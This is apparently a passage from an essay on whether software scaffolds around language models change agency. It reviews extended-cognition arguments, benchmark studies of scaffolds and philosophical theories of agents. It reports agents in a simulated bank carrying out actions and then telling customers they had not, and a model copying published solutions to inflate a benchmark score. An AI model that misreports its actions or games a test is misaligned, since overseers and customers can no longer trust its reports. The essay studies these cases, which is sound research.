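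Clark's condition of automatic trust is more awkward. One early agent for ARC-AGI-3 accepted a guess as fact because its summary listed the guess as confirmed, just as Otto trusts his notebook. Later agents that checked their notes against a complete log performed well partly because they didn't have to trust the notes. By Clark's standard, the more an agent checks its notes, the less they count as part of it. An agent that accepted every line would have the most closely integrated memory, but it would also be the easiest to deceive by editing the file, so agents that check their notes are a better choice for safety.

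A line that the model wrote into its notes meets the condition of past acceptance, if producing a line counts as accepting it. A log that the scaffold records automatically does not, and neither do the publications that Smart and colleagues loaded into Digital Andy's store. The model also can't tell from a line's text alone whether an earlier call wrote it.

Adams and Aizawa would begin with the model. Its notes are ordinary words, which get their meaning from convention. Its internal patterns of activity came from training, and nobody agreed on what they would mean, just as nobody agreed on what neurons mean. So Adams and Aizawa's reason for denying that conventional signs have meaning of their own does not apply to these patterns. The patterns may still lack meaning of their own, and if they do, adding a notebook would not help.

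Adams and Maher's condition applies to the whole system. If taking responsibility includes withdrawing a claim that turns out to be wrong, Claude Opus 5 fell short when it left contradictory claims about a game piece in its notes.

Sterelny's scale gives a mixed result. Astra wrote some notes in a shorthand it had made up for one game, so Astra and the notes were closely fitted to each other. But a second agent could start with a copy of the same file, which makes the file more like a library book than a memory.

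Keith Butler, another critic of extended cognition, argued that a notebook can't be part of the thinker because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark replied that this standard would also exclude much of the brain, since stored memories don't make decisions. In a language-model agent, the scaffold can block a tool call or stop the run, so the final decision is often made outside the model. Butler's test might therefore identify a short piece of permission code as the thinker.

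Clark's organism-centred view is also hard to apply, because an agent has no organism. The model is the obvious centre, since it produces the plans and requests the tools. But a user could replace the model halfway through a job and keep the files, and the new model could carry on towards the same goal, whereas giving Otto's notebook to someone else would not get Otto to the museum.

Otto was an agent long before he had a notebook. If he lost it, he would still want to see the exhibition, and he could ask somebody for the address. If a scaffold kept neither the conversation nor the notes, the model's next call would have no record of the goal. The notes are therefore more important to the agent than the notebook is to Otto. This weakens Rupert's objection in one respect, because his view explains thinking by starting with an organism that has its own goals and lasts from day to day, and a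 model by itself is a poor substitute for one.

The same difference also makes Otto's example less useful as an argument for language-model agents. Clark and Chalmers start with someone who already thinks and wants things, and argue that his mind includes more than his brain. Their argument can't show that adding an external store of information turns a non-agent into an agent. Parts that aren't agents can form one when they are joined in the right way, as neurons do, but a case for language-model agents would have to rest on how their parts work together.

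## How much changes when only the scaffold changes

Comparisons that keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold can measure what the scaffold contributes, even if we haven't settled whether it is part of the thinker. Most of them use programming tasks, because a computer can check the results. In SWE-bench and its successors, an agent receives a description of a fault or missing feature in a real program and edits the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. In published results, the effect of changing the scaffold ranges from almost nothing to more than the differences between leading models.

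### Comparisons that found large effects

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% with Claude Code, according to public leaderboard figures cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in that paper that the six leading models were only 4.9 points apart when all of them used SEAL, so changing Claude's scaffold made about twice as much difference as changing the model. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that, on the older SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

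A gap like this may not be entirely due to skill. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and found that one leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still solved only 237 of those tasks when GitHub was blocked. A scaffold with better web access could therefore raise a model's score without improving its programming.

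Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold had no retries, checks or compaction, while the fullest had all three and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised the models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by at most 5 points. The scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance in the scores as the model did. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard, which keeps the model's share small. They limit their claim to models of comparable ability.

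Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied in 2026 how much performance a given amount of money buys. They used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost on several benchmarks. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

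Most of the scaffolds in these data were specialized and ran on only one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may fit their benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere. The researchers also compared the specialized scaffolds with just one general-purpose scaffold, and a better one would have made the specialized ones look less effective.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent differences, from tests of 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks two leading models solved.

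| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

With OpenHands, Claude solved five more tasks than GPT, but with Pi it solved 19 fewer. Neither model did best on these tasks with its own developer's scaffold, although Claude did best with Claude Code on the other two benchmarks. Training a model with a particular scaffold may help, but it doesn't guarantee the scaffold will suit every task.

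### Comparisons that found small effects

After cleaning up SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds on all 642 remaining tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model little more than a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
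| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues then split the variation in whether individual attempts succeeded by source. Differences between tasks explained 32% of it, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. Most of the rest was unexplained.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks with each of two models. Success rates with the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, but token use differed greatly. With one of the models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, the agent used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose scaffold and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode did not take many more turns than Goose, so most of the difference came from using more tokens per turn, perhaps because OpenCode sent the model a much longer record each time. The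 scaffolds may also count tokens differently.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because an effect that explains 0.3% of the variance can be larger than that figure suggests. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is close to 0.25 when p is near one half. Claude Opus 4.5's two scores, 45.9% and 55.4%, each lie 4.75 points from their average. If both scaffolds attempt the same number of tasks, the scaffold contributes 0.0475², or about 0.0023, to the variance, which is 0.9% of the total. A gap that would reorder a leaderboard therefore explains less than 1% of the variation in individual results, because most of that variation comes from differences in task difficulty and from chance.

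Zhang and colleagues compared variances between average scores, which leaves out the variation between tasks, so comparing the two studies means comparing the scaffold's effect with the model's in each. In the study by Dan and colleagues, the model explained about nine times as much variation as the scaffold, roughly the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. The choice of models and scaffolds can account for much of this difference. In Dan and colleagues' study, Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two models, while the models in Zhang and colleagues' study were closely matched. Dan and colleagues tested only scaffolds that were working products, while Zhang and colleagues included one that didn't retry after an error. Two of the models in Dan and colleagues' study also solved over 95% of the tasks with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could barely raise their scores.

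Results also change by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models with three scaffolds, then repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically switched the result of 13% of the tasks between pass and fail. Changing the scaffold also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall score, so two runs can have the same score but succeed on different tasks.

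With only 45 tasks, an experimenter would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time. A study this small can easily miss a real effect or show one that doesn't exist. In Vats and Golev's largest comparison, the 8-point gap had an uncertainty range from 0 to 18 points, which is consistent with both no effect and a very large one. Liu and Han's study gives better evidence because it used 445 tasks. They could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

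The exceptions depended on the combination of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds on the larger set. This model sometimes exceeded the limit on reply length. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 attempts ended with a reply cut off in the middle, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, although the improvement was small enough to be chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

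Li and colleagues found similar causes when they read the records of their runs. Kimi K3 often requested an edit without including the text to insert. OpenHands, which stops a run after several identical failures, stopped 48 of Kimi's runs for repeating this mistake. Pi sets no time limit on commands unless the model sets one, so 34 runs stalled on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set time limits on most of its commands, which helps explain why it did so well with Pi.

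Many of the large effects thus seem to arise because some scaffolds hinder some models, as the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold did when it deleted the model's reasoning. Such a problem can make a scaffold's effect look very large, but fixing it can help only once. Liu and Han cite an extreme example, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

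The effect of a scaffold also depends on the kind of work. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks and found that the better scaffold depended on both the model and the field of science. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely the rankings of models under different scaffolds agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing scientific results, and 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks, though with wide uncertainty. CORE-Bench Hard is also where Gundlach and colleagues found some of the biggest differences in cost, so a scaffold can evidently help most models a great deal and still leave their ranking much the same.

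### Stronger models and very weak ones

If scaffolds mainly compensate for a model's weaknesses, they should help less as models improve. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard results reported in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fit that prediction. OpenHands scored 13.6 points more than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points more with the later Claude 4 Sonnet.

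A stronger model leaves fewer failures for a scaffold to fix, so a scaffold's lead is bound to shrink somewhat. But OpenHands also fixed a smaller share of the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47.2% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, and OpenHands' lead equaled 29% of those failures. Claude 4 Sonnet failed fewer tasks with mini-SWE-agent, and the lead equaled only 16% of them. The share barely changed for another entry, which Hu and colleagues list simply as "Tools", falling from 22% with the older model to 21% with the newer one.

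Hu and colleagues also ran their own comparison of two scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. That is a fall from about 18 tasks to eight, and repeated runs could easily differ by that much. With the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle ones more. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two scaffolds were almost level at 34.3% and 33.7%.

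DeepSeek-R1 made about eight tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so it barely used OpenCode's extra tools. The next model up made more than twice as many calls in OpenCode as in mini-SWE-agent. A model benefits from better tools only if it can request them correctly and use the results. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a study in which Cho found that very small models could do worse with a minimal command-line scaffold than with no scaffold.

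The pattern reverses on more open-ended work. ProgramBench requires an agent to write a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models consistently did better on it with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Starace compared five models on GAIA, a benchmark of research-style questions, and had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but at the harder level the most capable model gained the most from it. A scaffold therefore seems to help less once a model can do a kind of task without it, and to help again on harder tasks where the model is just becoming good enough to use it.

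On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues also added the parts of a scaffold one at a time. With Qwen3.7-Max, tools for handling files raised the score by 4.6 points. Helper agents with task-specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9. A to-do list for planning helped only a little. Compaction lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because the summaries lost requirements that the agent needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 points, less than the sum of the two largest individual gains.

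### Succeeding more often, or at more tasks

A higher score can mean that the agent succeeds more reliably at tasks it could already do sometimes, or that it succeeds at tasks it could never do before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. They distinguish them using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

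To estimate it, researchers run an agent n times on a task and count the successes, c. They then imagine picking k of the n attempts at random. The probability that all k are failures is the number of ways to pick k failures divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. They average the result over all the tasks. With one attempt, pass@1 is just the ordinary success rate. When k equals n, the measure is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once.

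Suppose there are two tasks and four attempts at each. An invented example shows how two new scaffolds could improve on an old one in different ways:

| | Successes on task A | Successes on task B | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 12.5% | 50% |
| New scaffold that elicits | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| New scaffold that expands | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 100% |

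Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite the scaffolds of smaller models and test each version, while the smaller models' weights stayed fixed. One benchmark was LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges in a case. The old scaffold put some solved cases into the prompt. The new one built a memory store from the same pool of solved cases and looked up what was relevant to each new case. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, 64 times on each of 100 cases and compared it with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

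| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, old scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| Smaller model, new scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| Larger model, old scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |

The smaller model with the new scaffold easily beat the larger model on a single attempt, but the larger model was ahead with 11 or more attempts. Of the 25.1 points that the smaller model gained on single attempts, 21.0 came from 49 cases that it had already solved at least once with the old scaffold, so most of the improvement came from eliciting ability the model already had.

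With the new scaffold, the agent also solved seven cases that it had missed in all 64 attempts with the old one, but no longer solved four that it had sometimes solved before. The seven new cases contributed 4.6 points to the gain, so the agent solved them in about two-thirds of its attempts on average. That is too often to be luck, so the new scaffold did expand what the agent could solve, by a small number of cases.

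A question from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles, gives a clearer example. The agent needed an article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold made two searches, the second of which only restated the question, and missed the article in all 128 attempts. The model reported that the producer was not mentioned. The new scaffold searched for the name that had turned up in the first search. It found the article 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

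This is expansion by Kim and colleagues' measure, because the agent went from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding. The model's weights had not changed, though. The agent gained a way to reach the article, which the model could evidently use as soon as it received it. Kim and colleagues suggest that such gains are easier to find in tasks where the agent's actions determine what it learns next. LawBench offers less room for them because the case and the pool of examples are fixed.

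Compared with using a stronger model, changing the scaffold helped least on hard tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts with the old scaffold, and 70.7% to 73.2% with two new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the old scaffold. None of the 40 scaffolds from one round of rewriting matched the larger model on these questions at any number of attempts. When Kim and colleagues included more hard questions in the rewriting process, the smaller model's success on single attempts rose almost to the larger model's level, but it did not solve any more of the questions within 128 attempts.

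These percentages correspond to 29, 30 and 32 questions out of 41, so the larger model's final lead was only two or three questions. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, new scaffolds increased the number of hard tasks the agent could solve, but the best one only matched the same model set to reason for longer. The general pattern is plausible, but these samples are too small to establish a limit on what a better scaffold could do.

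The new scaffolds also included assumptions from the tasks they were developed on. When Kim and colleagues tried the text-classification scaffold on three new sets of tasks, its coverage after 64 attempts was lower than the old scaffold's on all three. One set required exactly one label for each message to a bank. The scaffold had a rule, suited to legal cases with several charges, that allowed more than one label if there were many short ones to choose from. A message from a customer who lived in the United States and needed a new card therefore got two labels, when only one was correct. Like a trained habit, the rule depended on a cue that had worked before, and nothing checked whether the new situation was similar.

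Whether elicitation or expansion matters more depends on how the agent works. If tests can identify a correct answer, one success in 64 attempts may be enough. Voting of the kind MAKER used would discard such a rare success. An agent that sends an email or makes a payment gets only one attempt, so a rise from 19% to 44% could matter much more than a few newly solvable tasks.

### When the scaffold changes conduct

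Scaffolds can also change whether an agent follows rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested this in a simulated bank, with four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases each. The agents could move money, refund fees and process applications, and had to follow a manual based largely on European law. In one scaffold, ordinary code first looked up the customer's details, and the model then returned a list of actions and a message to the customer. In the other four, the model called tools one at a time. One of those scaffolds required the model to search for the rules, another added a long customer history, and a third sent every proposed action and message to a second copy of the model for review.

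Averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%, depending on the scaffold. For one Qwen model it varied by 11.5 points, enough to move that model from first place among the four to last. For one of the DeepSeek models, the scaffold made no detectable difference. Huyut's direct test of whether the scaffold's effect differed between models fell just short of statistical significance, so this difference needs to be tested again.

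The reviewer reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. The long customer history raised violations slightly, to 11.1%, although nothing in it was harmful. No scaffold fixed the agents' errors on rules that required counting days. They often allowed customers to withdraw from a loan after the 14-day limit, and the reviewer didn't help, presumably because it made the same counting mistake. The models were moderate in size and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might count days correctly.

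In 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal and then wrote that it could not do so because the deadline had passed. The share was highest, at 41%, in the scaffold that asked for the actions and the message together. In several of those cases, the model listed the withdrawal as an action, then corrected its date calculation partway through the message. The order in which the scaffold asked for the two parts explains these cases better than any aim to deceive. Huyut's scripted customers asked for an exception as if the bank had already refused, which may also have encouraged the denials.

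Huyut found the violations in these cases because the scoring program read the log of executed actions. Someone who read only the conversation would have recorded the cases as correct refusals.

### What the scores leave out about agency

Two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. In Vats and Golev's comparison, agents in the Goose scaffold stopped without a solution in 35 of 100 runs and never submitted a plausible but wrong one. In OpenHands, only four runs stopped without a solution, while 14 ended with a plausible but wrong one and 12 ran out of turns. The contrast appeared with both models, so much of whether an agent gave up or kept going depended on the software. Persistence was not a sign of success, either, as Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

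A benchmark score also combines the model's initiative with the scaffold's. Li and colleagues examined 192 points where something went wrong in matched runs with the OpenHands and Pi scaffolds. The model started the response in 180 of them, usually by diagnosing the problem or making a specific repair. The scaffold in these runs determined whether the error message reached the model in a usable form. If a command hangs without a time limit, the model gets no chance to recover, and the benchmark records the same failure as if the model had ignored the error.

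Most benchmarks reveal little about foresight, because each task comes with a goal and ends before the agent's choices can cause trouble later. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closer with chains of coding requests, in which each request applies to the code the agent left after the previous one. On 58 of these chains, none of four models had a higher success rate with any of three other scaffolds than with mini-swe-agent. Those three scaffolds started afresh on every request, with only the code carried over. A scaffold that also kept notes on earlier requests might have done better, but the benchmark would still have supplied each new goal.

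## Whether new software alone can carry a system across an agency threshold

A new scaffold often adds a few points to an agent's score on short tasks. The same improvement may matter far more on a long job, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin all the later work. An agent could therefore cross a performance threshold without gaining any new kind of ability. It is harder to say whether new software can turn something that isn't an agent into one.

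### Small improvements on long jobs

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of an agent that designs and follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy, but could still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge instead of the oven. An agent working alone builds on a wrong answer that a user in a conversation could ignore.

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that its mistakes are independent, and that any one of them ruins the job. It then completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of job that the agent completes half the time:

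n = ln 2 / (−ln p) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

If the threshold is completing 100-step jobs at least half the time, an agent crosses it when its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%. A scaffold can produce this rise without changing the model's weights, for example by adding checks that catch and repair half of the model's mistakes.

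Success on long jobs can jump without any sudden change inside the agent, because a long job either succeeds or fails. Halving the agent's mistakes only doubles the length of job in the last column and hardly changes the score on 10-step jobs. The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole job done.

Real mistakes are not independent, though, and checks tend to miss those that the model makes consistently, such as the errors in counting days in Huyut's simulated bank. If the model can't do a necessary step, the scaffold has to add a tool that can, because more care with the other steps won't help. Scaffolds that were already working products also differed little in the larger programming comparisons. But GPT-6 Astra reached a much higher level on ARC-AGI-3 with the same weights and different software. New software can therefore carry an agent across a performance threshold, but most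 new scaffolds probably won't.

One could instead apply the threshold to the model, judged by the best it could do with any scaffold. New software could then show that a model was already past the threshold, but could never carry it across.

### When every part is necessary

If an agent needs several parts, adding the last one can have a large effect. Suppose we rate an agent's memory, planning and ability to act from 0 to 1. An additive score averages the three ratings, so strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. An all-parts-needed score multiplies them, so a zero for any part makes the total zero. The ratings below are invented.

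| | Memory | Planning | Action | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0 |
| With a better planner | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| With a poor memory store | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| With a good memory store | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If agency is scored as the average of the components, the better planner and the poor memory store raise the score equally. If it is scored as their product, the better planner adds nothing until the agent has some memory, while a good memory store raises the score from zero to a half. That jump depends on the order in which the engineers added the components, so it doesn't show that memory is what makes something an agent. If they had started with memory and planning and added tools last, the tools would have produced the jump.

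*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets an explicit threshold for agency. An agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment must always influence what it does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals must change all three in turn. The history is what this individual has learned and achieved, and the repertoire is the set of ways it can act, which it must be able to extend. The agent must also develop goals beyond those it started with, as a capuchin monkey may do when it learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack open everything else it finds. It doesn't have to be alive or conscious.

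Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this model to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4, could search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. However, it started afresh after each experiment and had a fixed set of four modules. Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose characters each kept a "memory stream", a growing text record of what they had observed and done. The program fed relevant memories to a language model, which wrote each character's plan for the day. One character's goal was to organise a Valentine's Day party, and others changed their plans after receiving an invitation.

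Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the Smallville characters fit their model, though only inside the simulation. They propose combining Smallville's memory with Coscientist's tools and letting the system adapt its tools or write new ones, and they argue that the result could count as an agent. These additions are all software, so if the argument is right, a scaffold could carry a system across their threshold.

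Their evidence that all the parts are necessary is weaker than the proposal. They argue that the illusion of agency shatters when one factor is missing, but they cite Park and colleagues' finding that characters became less believable when they couldn't reflect on their memories or make plans. That gradual loss fits an additive score at least as well as it fits a requirement that every part be present. Looking believable is also different from being an agent, and Park and colleagues compared their characters to animated Disney characters.

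It is also unclear what counts as a new goal. If accepting a party invitation counts, a current agent that keeps notes, revises its plans and writes its own tools may already have crossed the threshold. If the goal has to matter to the system in some further way, combining the two scaffolds might not be enough.

Parts of a system can also help one another without all being necessary. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* lists what a model without a scaffold lacks, including memories that carry over between conversations, lasting goals, a workspace for imagining new situations and the control to follow a long plan. If you insult a chatbot, it may reply angrily, but if you delete the insult from the prompt, no trace of the quarrel remains. Buckner treats the model as one component of a larger system, in which each part makes up for weaknesses in the others. Two parts may contribute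 more together than separately, and there need not be a point at which the whole system suddenly becomes an agent.

Other definitions have no fixed threshold. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) defines a system as having agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of environments, to achieve coherent goals. A chess program pursues its goal well, but only in chess. A language model can deal with far more situations, but an irrelevant detail in its prompt may change what it does. By this definition, adding a memory store might make an agent's goals more coherent but leave it just as sensitive to irrelevant details.

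Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil prefer a threshold because people treat agents differently from machines. We rely on a machine with safeguards in place, whereas we may trust an agent with responsibilities. This is a good reason to draw a line, but people can draw one on a gradual scale, like an exam's pass mark, so a system that gains two points and passes has not necessarily become a different kind of thing.

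### Beliefs and desires in a text file

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the most detailed argument that a scaffold can make this kind of difference. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether an AI system's life can go well or badly, which depends partly on whether it has beliefs and desires. They doubt that a model alone has stable enough desires to count as an agent. In Smallville, however, the scaffold stores observations, goals and plans as sentences, and those sentences affect what the character does next. They compare the model to the resulting agent's cerebral cortex.

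They test the character who organised the party against several theories of what a desire is:

- Dispositionalists think that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character went round inviting the other residents and asked what activities they would like.
- Interpretationists think that a system has a desire if its behaviour makes sense as a rational attempt to satisfy that desire. Without the party, the character's many conversations would have little in common.
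- Representationalists think that a desire is an internal representation that has a meaning and affects behaviour. The sentences in the memory stream do both, so the characters have a "language of thought", and it is English.

Not every theory gives this result. Psychofunctionalists define beliefs and desires by the roles scientists find they play in human psychology, so on their view a language-model agent may be too different from a human to have them. Some philosophers also think desire requires the capacity to feel pleasure.

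If one of the three listed theories is right, new software can give a system beliefs and desires that the model alone lacked. The argument is persuasive for behaviour, because the character would have no lasting tendency to organise a party without the memory stream. It is less persuasive for representations, since the sentence about the party affects the character only because training has made the model respond to such sentences. If a programmer replaced it with a sentence about learning the violin, the character would start practising the next day, whereas nobody can change what a hungry crow wants by editing a line of text.

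These theories might seem to give beliefs to puppets too, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest also requiring that the explanation of a system's behavior not include someone else's thoughts about that behavior. A marionette can behave in complicated ways, but the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement are part of its explanation. The same condition excludes companies. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and the lawyer has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

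This condition has odd results for scaffolds, because it seems to measure supervision as much as the presence of a mind. MAKER's planning came from its designers, but they did not think about each of its million moves, so it is not a marionette in this sense. An agent whose user approves every email is closer to being one, because the user's beliefs about each email help to explain why the agent sends it. Under this condition, turning off the approval step could bring the agent closer to having real desires, even though its memory, plans and goals stay the same.

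### What a scaffold leaves unchanged

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents are not normal agents, whatever software surrounds the model. Models keep no record between calls, their outputs vary at random, small changes in wording can alter their behaviour, and everything reaches them as text or something encoded like text. A memory store changes none of this because it is "just another form of context".

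Perrier and Bennett think an agent needs a stable identity. An observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent during a run and from one run to the next, and its descriptions and actions must be reasonably consistent. But two agents can share a model and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are separate agents or two views of one system. A human being stays the same person however others describe them, and the law keeps a company in existence, but a language-model agent has nothing comparable to fix its identity.

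A memory store leaves the model unchanged, but the whole agent doesn't have to share the limitations of one part. A pocket calculator can have a memory key even if the circuit that adds numbers keeps no record of earlier sums. Randomness is also not always a weakness. MAKER's voting worked because a second call to the model rarely repeated the first one's mistake.

Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, because each stored note adds text that could mislead the model. Perrier and Bennett accept that the practical importance of these issues is largely an empirical question. They want developers to measure how well each scaffold keeps an agent's identity and behaviour stable. Those measurements would be useful even to someone who rejects their view of agency, since a customer pays twice if two copies of an agent book the same flight.

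Barandiaran and Almendros make a more fundamental objection. In their view, an autonomous agent must meet three conditions:

1. It produces or maintains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
2. Its norms, which determine what is good or bad for it, arise from this process.
3. It is the main source of its interaction with the world, and regulates that interaction according to its norms.

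A bacterium swimming towards sugar is their standard example. Its metabolism makes the bacterium's parts, including its membrane. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps this process going, and some chemicals are bad because they damage it. By swimming, the bacterium changes what it meets. A hospital patient also benefits from a nurse's care, but the patient is not the source of the nurse's actions.

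A model does not maintain itself, and its training goals come from engineers. A scaffold partly helps with the third condition. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to a ball rolling down a fixed landscape, and suggest that an agent can rewrite the landscape because its outputs become part of its later inputs. They also compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some agency by using notes and photographs. But Leonard, like Otto with his notebook, already has a body to keep alive and purposes of his own.

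Suppose an engineer writes a scaffold that deletes an agent's files unless the agent earns enough money to pay for its computing. The agent would have something to lose. Barandiaran and Almendros would probably still deny that it meets their second condition, because the engineer chose the rule, while the need for sugar comes from the chemistry that produces the bacterium. One could reply that a norm's origin shouldn't matter if the system pursues it just as persistently. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can easily count as agents under an older view that defines the mind by how it processes information. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what agency is, and experiments on scaffolds can't settle it.

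They also wrote that these systems still scored far behind humans on tests of agents. Newer results, including Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, show that this is no longer true on some tests. Their three conditions do not depend on test scores.

New software can move a system toward a threshold based on how its parts are joined. It can make the planner use the current notes instead of an old copy, and let the agent add goals to its own list. But with fixed weights, the learning and most of the goals remain outside the model, so whether the system has crossed the threshold depends on whether its files are part of the thinker. Software that retrained the model each night on the day's log would bring memory and planning closer together, but only by changing the weights.

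### Goals and the observer

It may also be a mistake to look for the goal inside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal. By this definition, a mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze has the goal of reaching it.

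But a mouse could also take the same path because it wants that particular piece of cheese, any food at all, or an end to its hunger. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well the observer's model fits the system.

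They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were very simple and the program examined only their raw weights, not their activity while they ran.

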